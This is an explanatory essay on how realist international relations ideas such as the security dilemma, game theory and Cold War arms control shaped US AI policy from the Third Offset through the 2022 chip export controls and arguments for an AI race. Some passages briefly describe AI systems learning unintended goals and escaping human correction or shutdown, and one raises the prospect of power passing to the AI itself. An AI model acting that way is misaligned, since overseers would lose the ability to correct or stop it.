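# How Realist International Relations Thinking Shaped the Framing of AI Policy

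## Realist ideas about states, power and arms control

Realism is a family of theories in international relations, the academic study of how states deal with one another. Realists hold that states must look after their own power and security because no authority stands above them. Their ideas dominated American thinking about foreign affairs after the Second World War. From about 2017, officials and analysts in Washington applied realist ideas about rivalry, the balance of power, deterrence and arms control to artificial intelligence, and many of them came to treat AI as chiefly a contest among leading states, above all the United States and China. Some people who accept this great-power frame want their own side to win, while others want the rivals to deter one another and agree on limits. Critics answer that the contest is partly a political construction, or that racing endangers every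 side. Much of this debate repeats arguments among realists decades earlier about missiles and battleships.

### Anarchy and the balance of power

Realists use "anarchy" to mean only that no government stands over states. John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, compares it to a world without an emergency telephone number, where, in the words of a reviewer in the Virginia Quarterly Review, there is "no help on the line". In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis listed the assumptions that realists build on this idea: states are the main actors, their surroundings shape their conduct more than their domestic character does, and because nobody will protect them, they must be preoccupied with their own security, a condition realists call self-help.

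Kenneth Waltz gave the reasoning its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau had traced aggression to human nature, but Waltz looked at the structure of the international system, meaning the absence of a ruler over states and the way capability is spread among the great powers. In such a system, a state cares about how much it gains compared with a rival (relative gains) as well as how much it gains outright. Suppose a trade agreement would make one state 5 per cent richer and its rival 15 per cent richer. The first state may refuse the deal, even though it would profit, because it fears the rival could turn its larger gain into weapons.

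The balance of power refers both to the distribution of capability among states and to their tendency to build up their own strength or ally against whoever threatens to dominate. Waltz expected this balancing to recur whether or not any statesman intended it. But balancing does not run smoothly. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that fear holds coalitions together better than hope of gain, yet three coalitions against Napoleon still dissolved before the powers defeated him.

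Many international relations scholars approached AI through the balance of power. Bode (2024), in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, reviewed this literature and found that the work on strategy mostly adds AI to the field's existing concepts. If AI increases military and economic power, a lead in AI shifts the balance, and security competition over AI looks almost inevitable. Bode also noted sceptics, mostly scholars of military innovation, who doubt the premise that AI confers so large a military advantage.

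Realists disagree about how much power is enough. According to *The Best Defense*, an essay in The National Interest, the issue is whether states "satisfice", seeking power only until they feel reasonably secure, or maximize, continuing until they reach something like domination. Mearsheimer leads the maximizers, or offensive realists. They argue that a state cannot be sure of its rivals' intentions, and that friendly intentions can change, so a state is safest when it is stronger than all others. Because no state is likely to achieve that worldwide, Mearsheimer concludes that "the world is condemned to perpetual great-power competition". Defensive realists reply that bids for dominance provoke resistance and leave the bidder less safe. Waltz thought a state could be content with its place as long as the balance of power kept the peace.

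Offensive realism has drawn criticism from inside and outside the school. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, called the theory a major advance but thought its pessimism not fully justified, since Mearsheimer gives so little room to institutions and domestic politics. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, objects that Mearsheimer treats national survival as an absolute goal and neglects what economists know about scarcity. This second objection matters more for AI. If survival outranks everything, even a small chance that a rival will pull decisively ahead justifies almost any measure to prevent it, including building dangerous systems in a hurry. Governments that weigh one risk to survival against another will be slower to reach that conclusion.

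### The security dilemma

Two states can fall into an arms race even if neither wants anything the other has. John Herz (1950) called this the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups that live side by side without a common ruler fear attack, so they gather power to escape the power of others. This makes their neighbours feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which confirms the original fear.

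Jervis showed why the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself threaten others, is specific to life without a government above the parties. A householder can put bars on the windows without worrying anyone but burglars. Britain before 1914 had no equivalent, because a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open could also threaten any country with a coast or colonies. British ministers saw the new German fleet as a weapon aimed at them, and often overlooked that the British navy already threatened German trade and colonies.

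In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, or whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. Jervis asked how many dollars of defence it takes to offset a dollar of attacking force. If it takes 50 cents, one side's extra $100 million leads the other to spend $50 million, the first then responds with $25 million, and the increases keep shrinking. If it takes $1.50, the responses are $150 million, then $225 million, and they keep growing. The balance also affects how dangerous a crisis is, because when attacking is easier than defending, even a peaceful state has reason to strike first.

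The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Fortresses and fixed guns cannot advance into a neighbour's territory, so a state that relies on them reveals something about its intentions. Most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction hopeless, because whether a weapon seemed offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. Sir John Simon, then British foreign secretary, replied that there were clear cases on either side even if the line between them was blurred. Jervis combined the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

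| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states behave like aggressors. | The dilemma persists, but states can often find compatible policies. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible. An arms build-up gives warning. | Doubly stable. |

Jervis thought that most periods of history fit the top right-hand box. The years before 1914 were an exception. Statesmen believed that quick offensives won wars, so they armed and mobilized as if they were in the top left box. But trenches and machine guns had given defence an overwhelming advantage, and with better information they could have been in the bottom right. States can therefore enter an arms race because of what they believe about a technology, even when the technology itself does not require one.

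AI looks like a bad case on the second variable, because inspecting a data centre from outside reveals its size but little about whether the models inside will be used to design drugs or plan cyberattacks. The offence-defence balance in AI is much less settled, and analysts who disagree about it will also disagree about how far the comparison with 1914 holds.

### Two games

Jervis used two games to show what can stop states from cooperating. In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well, but one who runs after a rabbit spoils the hunt for the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by exploiting the other's cooperation. Jervis only ranked the outcomes, but giving them numerical values, with higher numbers better, makes the difference between the games easier to see.

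| Outcome for a state | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. In the stag hunt, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 1 + 3*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above one half. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

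If the 4 and the 3 are swapped, this result no longer holds. Restraint is now worth 1 + 2*p* and racing 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by 1 however likely the rival is to hold back. In a stag hunt, it may be enough for each side to show the other that it is holding back, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with inspections and penalties. Jervis noted that a prisoner's dilemma also becomes much more like a stag hunt if the players expect to meet again indefinitely, but they can't expect that in a race that one side could win for good.

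An analyst can easily misdescribe a game by leaving out one of its possible outcomes. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson considered what would follow if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but left out the case in which neither did. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis, who quotes the memorandum, remarked that the omission strongly biased the analysis.

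The right numbers for AI depend partly on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or what is good for people more broadly. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some outputs over others rather than by writing out its aims, and the system may learn to do whatever earned the reward, which can differ from what they wanted. If such a system is capable enough and acts on its own, the result could be loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. Cold War strategists used the same phrase for a different danger. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), the economist Thomas Schelling used it to mean the kind of accident that starts a war nobody planned.

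Much of the disagreement over AI policy is about which game states are playing. If someone expects the first state with superintelligence (AI that far exceeds capable humans) to gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals), they will probably value winning above mutual restraint and so see a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a stag hunt, where both states do best by holding back together, fear of losing can prevent cooperation. If holding back alone is worth −5 instead of 1, a state should hold back only when *p*, the probability that its rival will too, is above seven eighths. Jervis likewise thought that fear of being exploited was the main driver of the security dilemma.

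For someone who thinks a hurried winner would probably lose control of its own system, racing alone is worth much less, mutual restraint is the best outcome, and the game is a stag hunt. The danger can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. If mutual racing is worth 0 and holding back alone is worth 1, a state does best to race when it expects the other to hold back, and to hold back when it expects the other to race. But the harm from a runaway system might spread beyond the country that built it, in which case a state that holds back alone may suffer the disaster anyway.

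### Arms control as a branch of strategy

Arms control is restraint agreed between rivals. Schelling and Morton Halperin set out three aims for it in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961): to avoid a war that neither side wants, to hold down the costs and risks of competing in arms, and to limit the scope and violence of any war that does break out. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, calls these aims canonical.

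Having fewer weapons is not one of the three aims, which set arms control apart from disarmament. In the late 1950s most people regarded disarmament and military policy as separate matters, if not opposites. Schelling thought it an open question whether the United States should negotiate with its enemies for more arms, fewer arms or different ones. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in an operations research journal, shares the view in *Strategy and Arms Control*, describing the field as "an extension of traditional strategy" towards collaboration with potential enemies. Schelling's essay appeared in *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, whose contributors included Henry Kissinger, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Edward Teller, a physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, none of whom was regarded as a pacifist. *Realism*, a textbook chapter by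 Jackson and Sørensen, classifies Schelling under "strategic realism".

These writers worried most about surprise attack. Suppose two states both prefer peace, but whichever strikes first will destroy most of the other's missiles. Each knows that the other knows this. In a crisis, each has to consider that fear may lead the other to strike, and each one's precautions look like preparation for an attack. The solution is to make both sides' forces hard to destroy, so that waiting is safe. A state can therefore be safer when its enemy's weapons are well protected. Protecting both sides' forces produces what strategists call strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first or to race for an advantage.

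Arms control does not require goodwill. Schelling thought it might be hard to reach any real understanding unless both sides could acknowledge thorough distrust, and he pointed out that ancient despots who hated each other had managed by exchanging hostages. Arms control does not always require a treaty either. When Schelling wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a formal agreement, each presumably expecting the other to resume if it did. Schelling also acknowledged that judging whether a particular limit helps takes detailed analysis, which goes out of date. A satellite that gives friendly warning one year may be used the next to pick targets for a surprise attack. Analysis of limits on AI may go out of date sooner, because AI changes faster than satellites did.

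Jervis saw a tension between arms control and deterrence. Arms controllers fear wars that begin because reassurance failed, as perhaps in 1914, while deterrence theorists fear wars that begin because threats failed, as in 1939. Many people belonged to both camps. Schelling, for example, stressed reassurance when writing about arms control and firmness when writing about deterrence, though the two kinds of advice often conflict in practice. Jervis also thought that the breakthroughs of the Gorbachev years came more from change inside the Soviet Union than from ingenious schemes or shifts in power. This view is awkward for realists, who expect a state's domestic character to matter little.

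### Telling realism from its vocabulary

A claim about AI policy is realist when it is based on anarchy, capability and security, and would still hold if the states changed places. "If one country pulls far ahead in AI, others will build up or ally against it" is realist because any country could be the one that pulls ahead. "Democracies must beat autocracies" is ideological rather than realist. It rests on the view, which Jervis associates with Kant, Marx and Wilson, that war comes from particular kinds of state. A politician may well believe both claims, but one does not support the other.

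"Great-power competition" is a policy slogan. Mearsheimer uses it, and so do officials whose reasons have nothing to do with his theory. Talk of an AI race can likewise express a realist argument, a commercial one or just enthusiasm. Different schools of thought also share concepts. Herz, who named the security dilemma, called his own position "Realist Liberalism", according to *Navigating the 'Absolute Novum'*, a study of his work. In *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, Burton finds several approaches useful for thinking about AI, including the security dilemma, liberal ideas about rules and institutions, and critical theories about whose interests the language of existential threat serves.

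A resemblance between AI policy and realist ideas is poor evidence of influence. An official who has watched a rival build missiles can arrive at something like the security dilemma without having read Herz. Showing that realist thinking shaped a piece of AI policy takes at least one of three things: a borrowed concept specific enough to trace to its origin, a person who brought it from the study of great powers into work on AI, or a document that records the borrowing. A concept alone is the weakest evidence, because people do reinvent ideas. A person's career shows how the ideas could have reached AI policy, but not that anyone acted on them. Documents are usually the best evidence, though officials choose which reasons to publish.

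## How those ideas reached AI policy, 2017 to 2022

### The Third Offset Strategy

By the end of 2015, the Pentagon had tied AI to rivalry with Russia and China. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, was the main advocate of its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to preserve the American lead in conventional warfare. Work had led the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for about a year before he rejoined the Pentagon in 2014, according to the host of an event at Brookings (2016).

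An offset makes up for an opponent's strengths with better technology and new ways of fighting. In the 1950s, the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army. Once the Soviet Union matched American nuclear forces, the threat to use these weapons was no longer believable, so in the 1970s the Pentagon turned to precision-guided weapons. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) said at CNAS that the advantage from precision weapons was eroding. Russia and China were buying guided missiles, and the United States had spent 14 years absorbed by wars in the Middle East. He proposed responding with AI and autonomy: learning machines that could spot an attack coming, software that helped commanders decide, and people fighting alongside unmanned vehicles.

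The speech borrows unusually clearly from realism. Work said that great-power competition had returned, and that he would "borrow John Mearsheimer's definition of a great power". By this definition, a great power can put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the dominant state, and its nuclear weapons can survive a first strike. Work added that a defence programme should focus on what rivals can do and not necessarily on what they intend, which is also how realists reason. The speech easily passes the test for influence, because a senior official took a specific concept from a theorist he named, in a public document.

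But Work took less from Mearsheimer than the citation might suggest, using the definition as a yardstick for planning. He described the strategy as all about deterrence and, according to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), based it on the old military idea that a country should be strong enough to deter a war and able to win one if it has to. *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (2016), by US Navy captain Sadler, came closer to offensive realism. It also cited Mearsheimer, but defined a great power as a rational state that seeks survival through regional hegemony. The worry itself had more practical origins. Work pointed to Russian operations in Ukraine, where commanders came under artillery fire within minutes of using their radios, and to a 1993 Pentagon forecast that rivals would one day match American guided weapons.

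Work also warned against counting on a lasting advantage in AI, because private companies were driving it forward and everybody would have access to it. He thought the best the United States could do was keep moving faster than the countries copying it. Later advocates of an AI lead often neglected this problem. The early budgets were modest. Sadler put the 2017 request at $3.6 billion, less than 1 per cent of the defence budget.

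### China, Russia and Washington in 2017

On 20 July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council describes AI as a new focus of international competition and sets out to build a first-mover advantage for China. Under the plan, China would keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

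Much of the plan covers other subjects, such as economic growth, health care for an ageing population and the state's ability to maintain social stability. The State Council also admitted that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory and high-end chips. A reader in Washington could find support in the text for seeing the plan either as a bid for dominance or as an industrial policy with an ambitious deadline.

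Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race with China to this plan. The worry was a little older, since Work had said in 2015 that China was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy. The State Council justified its haste by noting that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security. Each government cited the other's efforts as a reason for its own. The security dilemma predicts this, but two governments that only wanted a useful technology might have written the same sentences.

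Six weeks later, Vladimir Putin gave a televised lesson to open the Russian school year and said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reported that Putin also thought it undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly and promised that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge as it shared nuclear technology. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, opens with the line about ruling the world. That line was a memorable statement of the great-power frame, but there is little evidence that it changed any particular American policy.

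The US National Security Strategy of December 2017 is much stronger evidence. It announced that great-power competition had returned after Americans had dismissed it as something from an earlier century (White House, 2017). It said that policy had for decades rested on the belief that supporting China's rise would make China more liberal, and it rejected that belief. It named its own approach "principled realism" and said the approach was realist because it acknowledged the central role of power in international politics.

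AI had only a small part in the 2017 National Security Strategy, which listed it among several priority technologies, alongside gene editing and nanotechnology, and noted that the field was progressing rapidly. The strategy called its approach realist but departed from realist theory in an important way. It described the rivalry with China and Russia as a contest between those who favour repressive systems and those who favour free societies, which attributes the conflict to the character of governments. The strategy made rivalry with China the main concern of American policy, and AI policy then developed within that concern.

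### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, in section 1051 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and asked it how the United States should develop AI to meet its national security and defence needs. The *Preface* to the NSCAI's final report lists the topics Congress wanted it to examine, beginning with national competitiveness and how to sustain technological advantage, followed by cooperation, the workforce, military risks and ethics. Congress's instructions to the commissioners therefore already included the great-power frame.

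Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, who had left the Pentagon in 2017, was the vice chair. Four others held senior posts at technology companies: Safra Catz at Oracle, Andrew Jassy at Amazon, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google. Another member, Jason Matheny, had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. None of the 15 was known as a theorist of international relations, so Work is the most obvious personal link between the commission and realist writing.

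The commission started work in the spring of 2019, sent Congress two interim reports, and published its final report on 1 March 2021. The NSCAI's *Final Report* argued in its executive summary that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. The commissioners called this predominance the backbone of the country's economic and military power, and thought China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years if trends did not change. They also wrote that AI was not even comparable to a general-purpose technology such as electricity, one whose effects come from wide use across an economy. Rejecting this comparison was important because, if AI does resemble electricity, a country gains mostly by using it widely, and being first matters less.

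The plan had two parts. To defend the country, the commissioners wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI throughout their work by 2025, and they took positions on autonomous weapons and the command of nuclear forces. To win the wider technology competition, they proposed a White House council led by the vice president, easier immigration for skilled workers, and doubling civilian spending on AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

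Computer chips were especially important in the second part. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work noted that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. The commissioners recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics, partly by building factories at home and partly by coordinating with allies to restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

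The commission was more cautious about cutting ties with China than its talk of winning suggests. The NSCAI's *Chapter 9* warned that separating the two countries' researchers and companies could hurt Americans, since those relationships were often good for both sides and for AI research. It proposed "targeted disentanglement", or separation only in sectors where national security was at stake, and a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing. Officials would use the dialogue to find areas for cooperation, such as climate change and disaster relief, and to raise concerns about particular uses of new technologies.

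Only some of the commission's claims are realist in the sense that they would still hold if the United States and China changed places.

| Claim by the NSCAI | If the two states changed places | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| China may overtake the United States in AI, which would endanger American economic and military power. | It holds. Any leading state could fear a rising one. | Realist |
| The nation with the most resilient and productive economy is best placed for world leadership. | It holds. | Realist |
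| Advances in AI build on themselves and reward whoever moves first. | It holds, if it is true of the technology. | Technical, though the realist case depends on it |
| China's progress is a security concern because a single-party authoritarian regime leads the country. | It fails. | Ideological |
| The competition is also about values. | It fails, because the values belong to particular governments. | Ideological |
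| The rivals should keep talking and cooperate on shared problems. | It holds. | Compatible with arms control and with liberal theories |

The fourth claim is the hardest to reconcile with realism. After describing the strength of China's companies, investors and researchers, the commissioners wrote that "none of this would concern us" from a national security perspective if not for China's authoritarian regime, which they said threatened American interests. A realist such as Mearsheimer would expect Americans to worry about a democratic China with the same laboratories and army. If the commissioners are right, the United States can safely help other democracies catch up, and political change in Beijing could end the rivalry. Realism implies that allies may become rivals too, and that a change of government in China would do little to end it.

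The commission drew more openly on Cold War practice than on realist theory. It called for a second National Defense Education Act; Congress had passed the first after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* objected to these parallels. Its reviewer thought that the commissioners had revived the claim of a weapons gap, with China in place of the Soviet Union, and that following their advice would divert money from medicine and climate change to military technology. The review also reported that the press had paid little attention to the report, while senior officials were reading it closely and with admiration. By then, Congress had put several of the commission's earlier recommendations into the defence authorization act for 2021.

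### Schmidt and Kissinger

Schmidt and Work opened their letter with a dilemma from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state whom many Americans saw as the embodiment of realist diplomacy. Kissinger had observed that statesmen have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and that they have often lost the chance to act by the time they know enough. Schmidt and Work used this to argue for making large decisions about AI without further delay.

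In 2021, Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher published a book, *The Age of AI*. That same year, as the NSCAI was closing down, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work. He modelled it on the Special Studies Project, which Kissinger had directed for the Rockefeller family's foundation in the 1950s to examine how the United States should meet the Soviet challenge.

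It is therefore well documented that Kissinger, a leading practitioner of great-power politics, worked closely with the most prominent advocate of an American AI strategy. His effect on that strategy is much harder to show. The passage in the letter is about acting under uncertainty and doesn't mention the balance of power. Someone calling for urgent action on a pandemic could quote it just as well. Some of the influence probably went the other way, since Kissinger was in his nineties when he took up AI and relied on technologists to explain it.

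Schmidt's own views stayed close to the commission's idea of partial separation. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) quotes him arguing in 2022 that some technological separation from China was necessary but that too much would harm American interests. He asked whether the United States should cut 15 per cent of its technological ties with China or 85 per cent. Realist theory explains why a state would worry about a rival's gains, but it doesn't determine how many ties to cut, so officials still have to estimate which exchanges help the rival more.

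### From existential risk research to Washington

Researchers who studied existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, had also been thinking about AI in strategic terms. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether the first project to build a superintelligent system would gain a decisive strategic advantage over everybody else. He considered the few years when only the United States had nuclear weapons as a precedent, and worried that competing developers would neglect safety in order to finish first. In 2018, his colleague Allan Dafoe published a research agenda for AI governance in which arms races and international security were major topics. Dafoe was a political scientist who had studied the causes of war, and he brought questions from international relations directly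 into AI research.

Bostrom's argument only partly overlaps with realism. Realists worry about which state will hold power. When Meyer reported on Putin's remark in 2017, he compared it with Bostrom's fear that one project might get far ahead of the others, and added that this could give enormous power to the developers or to the AI itself. Nothing in Waltz or Mearsheimer corresponds to an AI holding power, because they treat weapons as having no aims of their own.

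Money and staff soon connected this research with Washington. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Matheny became its director while also serving on the NSCAI. According to Transformer, he had earlier researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked for Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe led. Ben Buchanan, a faculty fellow, had written *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), which applied the security dilemma to hacking between states. The book is a documented case of a realist concept entering technology policy, and Buchanan later worked on AI in the White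 House.

Open Philanthropy explained its grant to CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, that national security officials often focus too much on technological superiority. Being ahead does not prevent accidents or dangers that emerge from the way many systems interact. Open Philanthropy also feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could greatly increase the risk of arms races and of situations in which a state strikes first because it expects to lose its weapons otherwise. The arms controllers of 1960 had the same concerns. The foundation hoped that well-informed advisers would bring these concerns into government, and one of CSET's stated goals was to prepare people for important policy jobs.

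Open Philanthropy remained CSET's main funder. When CSET announced a later grant, it put the total at more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025 and named the Hewlett Foundation among its other supporters. Open Philanthropy also paid for outreach about Danzig's report. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy funded the RAND Corporation as well, along with fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Herman Kahn and other nuclear strategists had worked at RAND during the Cold War, and Matheny became its president in 2022. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its own primary funder.

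These grants show what the funder hoped for and whom it paid, but not that anyone changed their views for the money. CSET's founding staff already had long records in intelligence, defence and cybersecurity. The ideas also had more than one source. Robert Work came to the great-power frame through military planning and Mearsheimer, while Bostrom and Dafoe came to it through the risks of advanced AI. By 2019, Matheny was serving on the NSCAI with Work and running CSET, which was funded by people worried about existential risk.

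### The export controls of October 2022

The United States had already tried to keep technology from a rival superpower during the Cold War, when it and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. Some restricted technology still got through. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes how a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery in violation of the rules.

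The first Trump administration returned to this approach with China. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, is the most detailed account of what followed. In 2019, the administration barred the Chinese company Huawei from buying American technology without a licence. Suppliers got around this by arguing that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. So in 2020, officials used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American technology. This let them stop a Taiwanese factory from selling chips to Huawei.

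Chris McGuire, who led research at the NSCAI, told The Wire China that his colleagues saw a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the Trump administration had demonstrated the legal tools for using it. At CSET, Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan helped write reports urging the United States and its allies to control the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In 2021, McGuire, Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and Matheny all joined the Biden administration, taking posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The new team had instructions as early as the presidential transition to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, supported them, and several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy.

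President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was preparing to begin full production of its H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, after China had held large military exercises around Taiwan, officials privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips to China. The full rules followed on 7 October. They restricted sales of high-performance chips and chipmaking machines, with a presumption that the government would refuse licences for China. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* called the rules a landmark in US-China relations.

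There is good evidence of influence here. The same people proposed restrictions at CSET or the NSCAI and then designed them in government, and officials who took part have described how it happened. The final policy went further than the commission's published summary, which had asked for controls on chipmaking equipment in coordination with allies. Biden's staff added controls on AI chips and went ahead while Japan and the Netherlands were still hesitating. In January 2023, both countries agreed to follow.

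The motives for Biden's policy are less clear than the route by which these ideas reached it. Transformer writes that the policy stemmed partly from a belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most mental tasks, would be decisively important. That may be true of some officials, but by Transformer's own account, such ideas became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when the controls were already in force. Phenomenal World emphasizes domestic causes. Supply shortages during the pandemic had made officials worry about depending on China, and rivalry with China helped Biden justify expensive support for American industry after Congress had rejected much of his social policy. Officials who cared only about American manufacturing therefore had reasons to favour part of the same programme.

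The controls fit realist theory closely because they put relative gains first. China accounted for 21 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, and the government was prepared to give up some of that income to deny China a larger benefit. Sullivan also changed the goal in a speech on 16 September 2022, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as semiconductors was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The NSCAI's target of two generations had implied that some lead would be sufficient, as a defensive realist might argue. Sullivan's goal had no such limit and was closer to offensive realism. It was also close to the pursuit of superiority that Open Philanthropy had warned about when it founded CSET.

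Nothing in these accounts shows that Sullivan or his staff took the new goal from Mearsheimer. They could have reached it from a belief about the technology alone. A government that believes each advance in AI makes the next one easier, so that a small lead can grow, will want the largest lead it can get, whatever it thinks about international anarchy.

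## The case for winning the AI race

The belief that a small lead in AI can grow underlies the case for primacy, the policy aim of staying clearly ahead of every rival. Its advocates disagree about how to stay ahead, and not all of them hold every part of the argument, but it usually runs as follows:

1. AI will be a main source of military and economic power.
2. AGI may arrive soon, and it will then help to build its own successors.
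3. The first state to have superintelligence may therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage.
4. A state cannot rely on its rivals to hold back, with or without a treaty.
5. It is therefore safer to lead than to wait.

The best-known full statement of the case for winning the AI race is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, after OpenAI had fired him. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for AGI at the same time, so he had a financial stake in his forecasts.

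### From a technical lead to dominance

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay in *Situational Awareness* on international politics, Aschenbrenner illustrates the military stakes with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs and sensors. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a state only one to three years ahead could have the same advantage.

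The Gulf War coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them. A superintelligent system might design a better missile in an afternoon, but its owners would still have to manufacture it. Aschenbrenner expects robots to take over the factories too, so that the leading economy might grow by tens of per cent a year and produce billions of drones. Much of his argument therefore depends on rapid progress in robotics. The main exception is hacking, because the software is itself the weapon.

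He thought AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027 and, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, expected superintelligence about a year later because AGI could do the work of AI researchers. Some people who oppose racing expect similar timing. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, but warns that unbridled competition invites disaster.

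Automated research would make a lead more valuable. If two states follow the same path a year apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. If automated research cuts the doubling time to a month, the same one-year gap makes the leader 2¹², or 4,096, times as capable. That is why advocates of primacy care about leads of a few months. The calculation assumes that progress does not slow down for lack of chips, electricity or experiments, and that the follower cannot steal the leader's work.

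Aschenbrenner thought theft was likely because security at American laboratories was so poor that China could take their key methods, or even the trained models, within one or two years. China could then run the stolen systems on its own hardware. It could already make chips comparable to Nvidia's older A100, and in the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He therefore wanted the laboratories locked down and the largest data centres built in America.

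A lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if its holder can use it before rivals catch up and it works against the strongest of them. Mearsheimer doubts that any state can dominate the whole world, but in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) he made one exception, for a state that could devastate its rivals without fear of nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner goes further than most realists in believing that superintelligence would produce such a state.

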